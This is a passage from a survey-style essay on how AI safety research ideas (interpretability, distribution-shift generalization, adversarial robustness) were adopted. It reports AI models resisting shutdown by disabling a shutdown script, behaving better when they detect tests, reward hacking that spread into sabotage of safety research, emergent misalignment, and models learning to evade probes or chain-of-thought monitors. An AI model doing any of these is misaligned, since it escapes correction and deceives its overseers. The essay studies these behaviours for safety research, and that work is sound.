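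Models trained on DNA or protein sequences predict them well, and sparse features can help show what biology the models have learned. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a protein model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind, but at most 46 clear matches among individual neurons. Some features also pointed to annotations that seemed to be missing from protein databases.

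The start-up Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, on the institute's DNA model. According to *Goodfire the startup trying to decode how AI thinks*, the partners first mapped concepts they expected the model to have learned, such as types of RNA, onto its activations. They then looked for biological concepts nobody had described. In January 2026 Goodfire claimed to have used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

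Safety researchers popularized this method for language models, but a DNA model has no overseer to deceive, and researchers judge a feature by whether it matches known biology or predicts something new. The safety motivation may not be entirely lost, because this work is close to Olah's idea of learning from a model without letting it act. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls the company's version of this idea "scientific abundance" and contrasts it with building a general superintelligence. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether such models replace powerful agents or are used alongside them, which the biological results don't show.

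### Influence on language research

The architecture and editing cases are striking but may not be typical. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for influence more systematically in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading NLP conferences, covering 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field.

The number of interpretability and analysis papers at these conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most of their citations came from outside the subfield. A random paper of this kind from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. More than a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on popular interpretability work proposed new methods. But the most prominent research relied on interpretability work less, and 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield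 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

Most respondents to the survey also thought that progress in NLP would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability. They considered it most important for research on bias and reasoning, while 31 percent thought it unimportant for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did.

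When asked why the work mattered, 90 percent of respondents chose understanding what models can and cannot do, 66 percent chose explanations for users, and 50 percent chose improving capabilities. Detecting deception was not among the popular reasons that Mosbach and colleagues reported. This fits the separate origin of NLP interpretability, but it is weak evidence about the safety community because the citation network mostly missed that community's blogs and forum posts. The category was also very broad, including any paper that mainly aimed to understand more deeply how language systems behave.

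A common complaint in the survey was that interpretability lacks practical use and does too little to improve models. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend more "actionable" work, such as work on fairness, efficiency and robustness. Some respondents rejected the demand for practical use and valued understanding for its own sake. The complaint is a poor guide for safety work, because an audit that finds nothing wrong may be very valuable even though it leaves the model unchanged.

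### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Safety researchers soon made a similar demand of themselves. At the end of 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests researchers can run on current models.

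The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had much to do with this. For much of 2024 it had worked on making them reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features, but nobody knew what a lower error was good for. When the team tried the features on tasks, the results were often disappointing. It had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams obtained different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The DeepMind team still found the method useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

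The team now starts with the simplest method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through math problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, guessed that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown, and rewrote the prompt to give shutdown clear priority. The model then always complied, and the researchers did not need to examine its activations.

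This shift changes what counts as success but keeps the safety aim, unlike the adoption of process supervision to improve accuracy. Researchers could still improve the test score and lose sight of the purpose. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep checking each test against the real goal.

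Critics doubted that this would be enough. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a field that has to beat simpler methods on a metric will keep whichever methods score best, whether or not they produce understanding. Another researcher, replying to the DeepMind post, argued that people who make major discoveries can rarely say in advance what those discoveries will be useful for. Nanda's team conceded that this might be true and wanted part of the field to continue undirected research. A long-standing sceptic, by contrast, called the retreat foreseeable and blamed the community's deference to Olah.

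The retreat may also have been premature. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than people had thought. One neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which had seemed arbitrary. Cammarata tested more images and concluded that it detects pointed objects. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Nanda objects that a harmless-looking neuron could still contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others, so labeling every neuron does not guarantee a complete picture.

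### Training with the detector

Goodfire wants to use interpretability while a model is learning. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* put the company's value at $1.25 billion in February 2026. An earlier version of Goodfire's website said its mission was to solve "the technical alignment problem". Its funding announcement, *Our Series B*, names model design and scientific discovery as the two main uses for its platform.

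In the company's illustration of "intentional design", a model trains on text that solves simple mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training would improve its mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the training signal into parts by scoring each sparse feature i:

scoreᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activations would affect the training objective. A large score, positive or negative, means the example is strongly related to that feature. A developer, or another model following written principles, could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because training still produces the same behaviour in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms work, though its current techniques handle only fairly simple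 behaviours.

The same method could filter out dishonesty or just make training cheaper. Goodfire promises both better alignment and learning from fewer examples and sees no conflict between them, but a customer might care only about learning from fewer examples.

Satya Benson objects in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) that training against an interpretability method eventually degrades the method, and calls the proposal an instance of "the Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose a probe detects deceptive thoughts and training penalizes whatever the probe detects. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a form the probe misses, and training rewards both equally. An earlier OpenAI experiment with chain-of-thought monitoring produced the second outcome in written reasoning.

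For this reason, some critics want to keep interpretability as a "held-out test set", meaning evidence that is never used in training. The safety argument for interpretability depended on its independence from what training rewards. A company could keep using probing, tracing and sparse features in its training software even after losing that independence.

Goodfire has two replies. First, in its experiments on false statements, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, while a second copy learns from the probe's scores. The learning copy cannot change the frozen copy's activations, so changing its own does not directly improve its score. Goodfire reports that the probe still worked on the trained model after training on up to billions of tokens. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result for one behaviour, and the learning copy could still learn to produce false statements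 worded so that the probe fails to flag them. Second, Goodfire proposes using fast tools in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, in which case a model that escapes one might escape the others too.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues for studying this kind of training before anyone uses it on the most capable models. It notes that safety researchers at several organisations already do such work. The argument seems right, since the objection is an empirical claim about how quickly a detector fails. But experiments on small models cannot show what a much more capable model would learn to hide.

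### Audits before release

While this argument went on, developers began to use interpretability for something close to its original purpose. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved especially well in them. It says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and weakened it by subtraction. The model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases.

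This is the clearest case in which looking inside a commercial model revealed something that was not visible in its behaviour. The tests were artificial, and subtracting a direction may disturb other parts of the model's processing, so the 8 percent is not an estimate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The method was very simple. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk, Nanda used the case to argue that researchers should try plain steering before more elaborate methods, since sparse autoencoders had done no better here.

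Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had tested the same ability in a controlled experiment earlier that year. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Because the successful teams had several kinds of access, the result does not show how much interpretability alone contributed.

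Developers now regularly cover such methods in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. Astral Codex Ten's guide to interpretability techniques is loosely based on a list that follows the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model.

Interpretability therefore does well on the fourth check, whether anyone still works on the open problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from AI companies, universities and independent safety groups. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect reward hacking from a model's activations while the model works.

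In November OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire and three other outside groups work inside the company. The Information reported that OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, for debugging as well as alignment, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Debugging can weaken a detector even if no training algorithm uses its output. If engineers adjust a training run each time a probe detects a problem, and stop when it no longer does, they may have fixed the behaviour or only selected a model in which the probe can't detect it.

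## Generalizing to unfamiliar situations: from misdirected goals to accuracy on shifted data

Developers use probes, audits and behavioural tests to examine a model in situations they can arrange, but they cannot safely create some of the situations that matter most, such as one where a system could do great harm and nobody could stop it. The original safety question was whether a system that behaved well in training would still pursue the intended goal in situations it had never encountered, including dangerous ones like this.

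David Krueger offers an analogy in his doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021). An antisocial person may behave well only because they fear what others would do. If they became much more intelligent and learned to avoid detection, they could stop behaving well even though their motives hadn't changed. Years of watching them under ordinary conditions might not have revealed the danger.

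This is an extreme case of distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and the data in use. The term covers a system that gains a new power to do harm, but also a speech recognizer trained on clear recordings and used in a noisy room.

### From goals to performance

Amodei and colleagues called their version of the problem robustness to distributional change. They wanted a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and recognizes when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

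They warned that an agent running a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that one region is short of power, and overload the grid. A diagnostic program might be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody reviews the case. A safety check that itself depends on machine learning might fail silently when the data change.

In each example the system is wrong about its situation, though its goal may be good. The antisocial person, by contrast, understands the situation but has a bad goal. Starting with mistakes about the situation made sense in 2016 because researchers could study them with ordinary image classifiers. But it also let researchers measure progress by error rates and confidence without examining systems' goals.

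The two requirements correspond to two research programmes, out-of-distribution detection and out-of-distribution generalization. The second has older roots in research on domain generalization, in which a model learns from several sources of data and must then handle a new one. Krueger notes that this research predates the deep learning boom that began in 2012.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A few months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple detector. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

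A classifier gives each possible class k a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The detector uses only the largest probability and flags the input if that probability is below a chosen threshold. Suppose a classifier has three classes and the threshold is 0.8. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 0.94, so the input passes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.67, so the detector flags it.

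The exponential function turns modest differences between scores into large differences between probabilities, so a classifier rarely gives its classes equal probabilities, even when the input belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged this, but their detector only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than inputs the classifier gets right. They found this pattern in tests on images, text and speech.

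They also gave the field standard tasks, with unfamiliar examples taken from other datasets or made by distorting images, and hoped others would beat their baseline. A method called ODIN soon did. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that in one test, when both methods were set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the baseline also accepted 34.7 percent of unfamiliar images, while ODIN accepted 4.3 percent.

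Krueger finds detection appealing for alignment because users are often content with a system that avoids catastrophe by recognizing its limits and switching to safe behaviour. He also argues that detection is likely to be easier than acting well, because one bit can express whether a system is competent to make a decision, while the right decision may take many bits. But he warns that the standard may be impossibly high if a single missed error could be fatal. Even in ODIN's result, 43 of every thousand unfamiliar images get through, which is excellent for sorting photographs but far too many if one of them could cause a disaster.

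These tests also score only whether the system flags unfamiliar inputs. In 2016, detection was a safety measure because a cautious action or a call for help followed it. A car that correctly flags an unfamiliar road at high speed still needs something safe to do next. The third of the four checks is whether the part the safety argument depended on survives, and here only half of it does, the detection without the response.

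### Learning what stays the same

Generalization research aims higher, at a model that gets the unfamiliar case right. An old statistical remedy gives more weight to training examples that will be common in use. If night scenes make up 10 percent of a driving dataset but 50 percent of real driving, each night scene counts five times. In general, the weight of an input x is

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is its probability in training and p\* its probability in use. This works only if the right answer for each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test this assumption without correct answers from the new setting, so a system that relies on it could fail silently.

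The remedy also does little about a model that has learned the wrong feature. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures may use the grass to recognize them, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues addressed this problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with a method that uses training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. The method is meant to favor features that are best used the same way in every environment, such as the animal's shape, over features like grass, which may be a strong sign of a cow in one country and a weak sign in another.

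The method looks for a representation Φ, which decides what information to keep, and a classifier w, which makes the prediction from it. Let Rₑ be the average loss, or error, in environment e. The method minimizes the sum of the losses under a constraint:

minimize R₁(w, Φ) + … + Rₘ(w, Φ), where w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment

If Φ keeps the grass, no single w can be best in both countries. Solving this problem exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers use an approximate penalty. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main theoretical guarantee covers only linear models with diverse enough training environments.

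Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed a simpler rule in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). They add the losses and then penalize differences between them:

total = R₁ + … + Rₘ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance of the losses from their mean, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 10 and there are two environments. A model with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, so its total is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. A model with losses of 0.35 in both environments has zero variance, so its total is 0.7. The second model has the lower total, although its average loss is higher. If β were below 2.5, the first model would have the lower total.

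"Extrapolation" refers to what happens if the shift continues. The first model's loss rose by 0.4 between the two environments. An equal further shift in the same direction would raise it to 0.9, while the second model's loss would stay at 0.35. The method gives slightly worse results on the training data in exchange for more predictable results elsewhere, which is a small alignment tax if the purpose is safety.

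The rule has a known weakness. If one environment is simply noisier than the others, the penalty can make the model equally bad everywhere.

### A safety motive that the paper left out

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues described distribution shift as an obstacle to moving prediction systems "from the lab to the real world". The main text of their paper never mentions alignment. Krueger's thesis reprints the paper and adds an alignment argument for it.

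Krueger argues there that training leaves much of a system's behaviour unspecified because many different solutions fit the training data. Someone interested only in capabilities may accept any solution that scores well, but people who care about alignment often prefer one to another even when their scores are equal. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations helps reveal which solution a system has learned, so it is better evidence about alignment than a test on familiar data.

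He adds that a system might generalize better than people do by using concepts that people cannot understand. He regards this as a success for capabilities but a serious problem for safety, because nobody could tell whether to trust the system. By this argument, a model's accuracy on shifted data could rise while the model became harder to supervise.

David Krueger says in a statement on his Future of Life Institute page that his primary goal is to reduce existential risk from AI. He lists invariant prediction, the approach behind both methods, among his interests, and he asks a question very close to the original one: "How can we get them to generalize in the ways we intend?"

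Krueger's paper shows why stated aims, the first of the four checks, are unreliable. Anyone who learned about risk extrapolation from the paper alone would have found only the practical motive. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), for example, uses both this method and invariant risk minimization for engineering predictions, which raise no question about a system's goals.

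In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger also says that machine learning researchers and people concerned with existential safety do not appreciate each other's perspective. He wants to close this gap partly because he doubts that technical work alone can make AI safe enough, and expects that people will sometimes have to agree not to build or use a system.

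### What the benchmarks measured

Krueger argues that a young field's choice of benchmarks can determine how much its progress helps or harms safety. The usual benchmark in this field measures accuracy on data from a source the model has not seen.

A test with coloured digits became the standard demonstration of the new methods. The model has to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and every digit is red or green. In the two training environments, 80 or 90 percent of green digits are in the higher group. In the test environment, only 10 percent are. Colour predicts the answer better than shape in training, but only shape works in all three environments. A model that uses shape alone can score at most 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

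A model trained simply to minimize average loss over all the training data learned to use colour and scored 17.1 percent on the test. Both new methods scored over 65 percent, but Krueger, Caballero and colleagues marked some of the results in this comparison as dependent on tuning with the test data.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined how much such choices matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped write the invariant risk minimization paper, built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing a model's settings. They argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete. When they implemented plain training carefully, it matched or beat the specialized methods' best results on all seven datasets.

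The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, that Krueger, Caballero and colleagues report. The last four columns use DomainBed, with settings chosen using only the training environments. VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome contain images of everyday things from different sources or in different styles.

| Method | Coloured digits, original test | Coloured digits, DomainBed | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
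| Plain training | 17.1 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.9 | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| Risk extrapolation | 68.7 | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

DomainBed averages over several choices of test environment, so its digit scores cannot be compared with those in the first column. Comparing methods within each column shows that the large advantage of the new methods disappears once researchers can no longer use the test environment to choose the settings. However, risk extrapolation beat both alternatives on two simulated-robot tasks with misleading features added.

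The rule about settings matters for the original safety question as well as for fair comparison. Nobody can tune a system on the dangerous situation, because developers need to know how it will behave before it gets there. DomainBed found that the specialized methods had not done better than plain training, which does not mean that plain training solves the problem. Krueger wrote in 2021 that invariant prediction had achieved limited success so far in making deep networks robust.

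*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as tumour images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data, or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Its 23 authors include people at a drug discovery company and at France's national institute for agricultural research. Models did substantially worse on the shifted data, and methods designed for distribution shift did not close the gap.

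Adopters in this field often do want to prevent harm. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites malfunctions in self-driving cars and errors in clinical systems. Accuracy on shifted data is a reasonable measure for both. For example, a program that correctly reads scans from a new hospital is safer for the patients there.

Their survey also uses the word "safety" broadly, to cover security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which it means wider access to AI. Trustworthiness, which requires a system to meet users' expectations in a verifiable way, comes closest to the original question. Under democracy, the survey includes data pruning, which trains a model on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset. The argument is that cheaper training lets more researchers build advanced systems and examine their safety. However, it also lets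 more people build such systems without examining their safety.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game used as a benchmark for how well agents generalize to new levels. The character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the end. An agent that has learned to get the coin therefore earns the same score as one that has learned to run to the right, even on levels they have never seen, so the score can't show which goal an agent has learned.

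Langosco, Koch and colleagues, including Krueger, separated the two possibilities in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by training agents on the usual levels and then putting the coin in random places. The agents still skilfully reached the end of the level, but often ran past the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. It differs from reward hacking because the reward had no loophole, since only the coin ever earned points.

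An accuracy score would fall in this test, but it could not distinguish an agent that stumbles into lava from one that runs straight past the coin, because both earn nothing. The second agent has kept all its skill, and a more powerful system with the same fault could do much more damage than an incompetent one. A detector based on confidence might not help either, since a level with a moved coin looks much like any other and the agent may run right as confidently as before.

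More varied training does help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the wrong goal less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin was placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

These results are encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which coincidence to break, while the original question concerns coincidences that nobody has noticed. Adding a little variety to the training data may not be enough, because Krueger, Caballero and colleagues had observed that a model trained in the ordinary way will keep using a shortcut if nearly all the data still fit it.

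*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin with no reward information from the new levels. But the agent kept learning on those levels, so it needed some experience of the new situation before it behaved correctly. That may be acceptable in a game, but it would not be in a setting where the first mistake could cause serious harm.

Methods such as invariant risk minimization still address the root cause of goal misgeneralization, which is that a system can confuse what it is meant to learn with something that always accompanies it in training. An agent can learn to go to the end of a level because the coin is always there, just as an image classifier can learn to detect grass because the cows in its training images always stand on it. But most benchmarks no longer show whether a system failed because it lacked skill or because it had learned the wrong goal.

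### Bad lessons that spread

The fourth check is whether anyone still works on the open problem. Safety researchers do, though often separately from the people who build methods for distribution shift. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques to see whether all seven would fail under the same conditions. They leave out learning under distribution shift, citing the risk extrapolation paper, but call it a promising addition because it differs so much from the techniques they cover.

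Language models have since brought generalization back to the centre of safety research. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans.

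A comparison model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user requested the code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

This is a question about goals in unfamiliar situations, which the accuracy benchmarks had not measured. It is only part of the original question, because the training data already contained bad behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a case closer to ordinary development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks, and it learned to cheat. It then showed other misaligned behaviour that the training had not rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

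In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such broad but uneven effects. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could fit the narrow training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also found that the model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. How far misalignment spreads therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had learned earlier, which its accuracy on the narrow task would not reveal.

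## Adversarial examples: from worst-case reliability to a standard perturbation test

Research on generalization mostly measures a model's average accuracy in an unfamiliar setting. For a system that must never fail badly, researchers also have to look for the inputs it handles worst, because a single rare input could cause such a failure. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail.

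The study of adversarial examples began outside safety research. Security researchers were writing about spam that fools filters by 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who had no security motive, reported a puzzling property of neural networks. When they changed the pixels of a correctly classified picture too slightly for people to notice, the network gave the picture a different label.

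Safety researchers took up the subject because it dealt with worst cases. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, and his colleagues called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". They wrote that some of the field's hardest problems concern agents much more intelligent than people, but that even simple models behave in ways their designers did not intend. They explained that defence is difficult because a model has to produce good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well only on the small share of inputs they usually encounter. The original safety question was therefore whether anyone could build a system that never fails catastrophically on any input.

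### The small-change test

Most research settled on a narrower problem. The experimenter takes a test image, lets each pixel change by at most a small amount, and searches for the change that most increases the model's error. Let x be the image, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the limit and L the model's loss:

worst-case loss = the largest value of L(x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

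Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the change is 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after the search. If a model gets 95 of 100 unaltered images right, and the search finds a change that makes the model misclassify 45 of those, its robust accuracy is 50 percent.

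In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues used the same formula for training. Their version of adversarial training minimizes the average worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unaltered images. At each step, the computer searches for a change to each image that raises the loss, then adjusts the model to classify the changed image correctly.

The test was attractive because a small change should not affect what a picture shows, so the changed picture can keep its label without anyone checking it. Laboratories that used the same images and the same limit on the size of the change could compare their results. The problem was also hard enough to be interesting. By mid-2018, other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

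Those failures reveal a weakness in the test, which is defined exactly but measured approximately. Finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case, so researchers rely on approximate searches. A defence can get a high score because the search missed harmful changes.

### Which attackers need an invisible change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attackers would have any reason to obey the small-change rule. Goodfellow was also a co-author. The table gives some of their cases.

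| What the attacker wants | What the attacker has to preserve | Why the small-change rule does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| To stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | A match that viewers can enjoy | The viewers accept obvious changes |
| To send spam | The advertisement | The sender creates the message from scratch |
| To spread malware | A program that still works | The programmer can rewrite the code freely |
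| To enter a guarded area despite a ban | A face that looks real to the guards | A disguise can change the face completely |
| To unlock a stolen phone | Nothing | No observer has to be fooled |

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real-world case in which attackers needed a change that nobody could notice. Researchers most often cited the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could knock the sign over more easily and reliably, and the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

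More than fifty recent papers used the small-change rule. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the papers that gave security as their reason only occasionally mentioned real examples and almost never discussed them at length. Most of this literature therefore does badly on the first of the four checks, the stated aim, even if one accepts security in place of safety. The papers rarely showed that their experiments served their stated purpose.

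A defence can even do well under this rule while making more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model, as many did. An attacker who can submit any image can wait for one of those mistakes, so Gilmer and colleagues argued that such a defence should count as less secure unless its designers can justify the extra mistakes. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors and added his own view to the paper. He thought that the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could easily find and repeat them, and that ordinary test images do not represent the conditions a system will meet in use.

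The paper also suggested that researchers could drop the security claim and present their defences as contributions to machine learning, since an error is worth removing whoever finds it. Researchers would then have been more honest about their work, but they would also have openly acknowledged the loss of its security motivation. The security claim did not persuade practitioners anyway. Four years later, *Ares* (2022), which introduced a tool for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, reported that the usual threat model still failed to motivate them.

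### The case for solving the simple problem first

Goodfellow and two colleagues had introduced the small-change test as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. One can also defend passing the test as a necessary condition for reliability, because if an invisible change can fool a model, the model is not reliable on every input.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, tracks progress on the simple problem. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 8. Models trained by Madry and colleagues' original method have a robust accuracy of roughly 45 percent. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent. They predicted that with larger models and more data, the figure would level off near 90 percent. Human accuracy also levels off at about 90 percent,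 because some permitted changes spoil the picture.

This is real progress on a hard problem, but after seven years the best model still failed on about a quarter of the pictures. The leaderboard also doesn't measure whether the solution works against other kinds of changes. Gilmer and colleagues had tested this on a small scale with Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the small-change rule. They altered only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change. People could still read every digit, but the model's robust accuracy fell to zero.

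*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini, Madry, Goodfellow and others, justifies testing robustness even when there is no attacker. A machine can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not. This is a good scientific reason to use the test, but it has little bearing on whether a system could fail catastrophically.

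The result is mixed on the third check, which is whether the part the safety argument depended on survives. The standard test still searches for the worst case, whereas most multi-agent debate drops the weaker judge. But the search covers only tiny changes to ordinary images, and the model usually has to answer even when it would be safer to decline.

### A contest without a limit

Some researchers tried to restore the broader question. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for classifiers that "never make confident mistakes". The team came from Google Brain and OpenAI and included Goodfellow, Christiano and Catherine Olsson.

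The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could study its code and submit any picture, however unusual, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. One confident wrong answer would defeat the classifier. To stop entrants from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first classifier to remain undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

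A warm-up before the contest used three fixed sets of altered pictures, two with small pixel changes and one with shifts and rotations. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to pass these particular tests without being robust. They wrote such a defence themselves, which showed how easily this could happen.

In September 2018, an ordinary image classifier scored 92.2 percent on the shifted and rotated pictures but only 1.6 and 4 percent on the other two sets. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, who later led the DeepMind comparison of process and outcome supervision, submitted a classifier that scored 100 percent on every test. According to the contest's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to its Good First Issue listing,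 *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Researchers had solved the fixed tests, but the open-ended contest that was supposed to follow apparently never took place.

### Redwood's injury filter

Robustness remained on the safety agenda. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Dan Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) listed it as one of four problems ready for research, separately from alignment. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an experiment that Christiano had proposed.

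In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that must never happen in use. They assumed that people can recognize a catastrophe by examining an output closely, but cannot examine every output once the system is in use. Some failures are so rare that ordinary training never corrects them, but they can still happen when nobody is attacking the system. An adversary can find these failures during training, when they do no harm.

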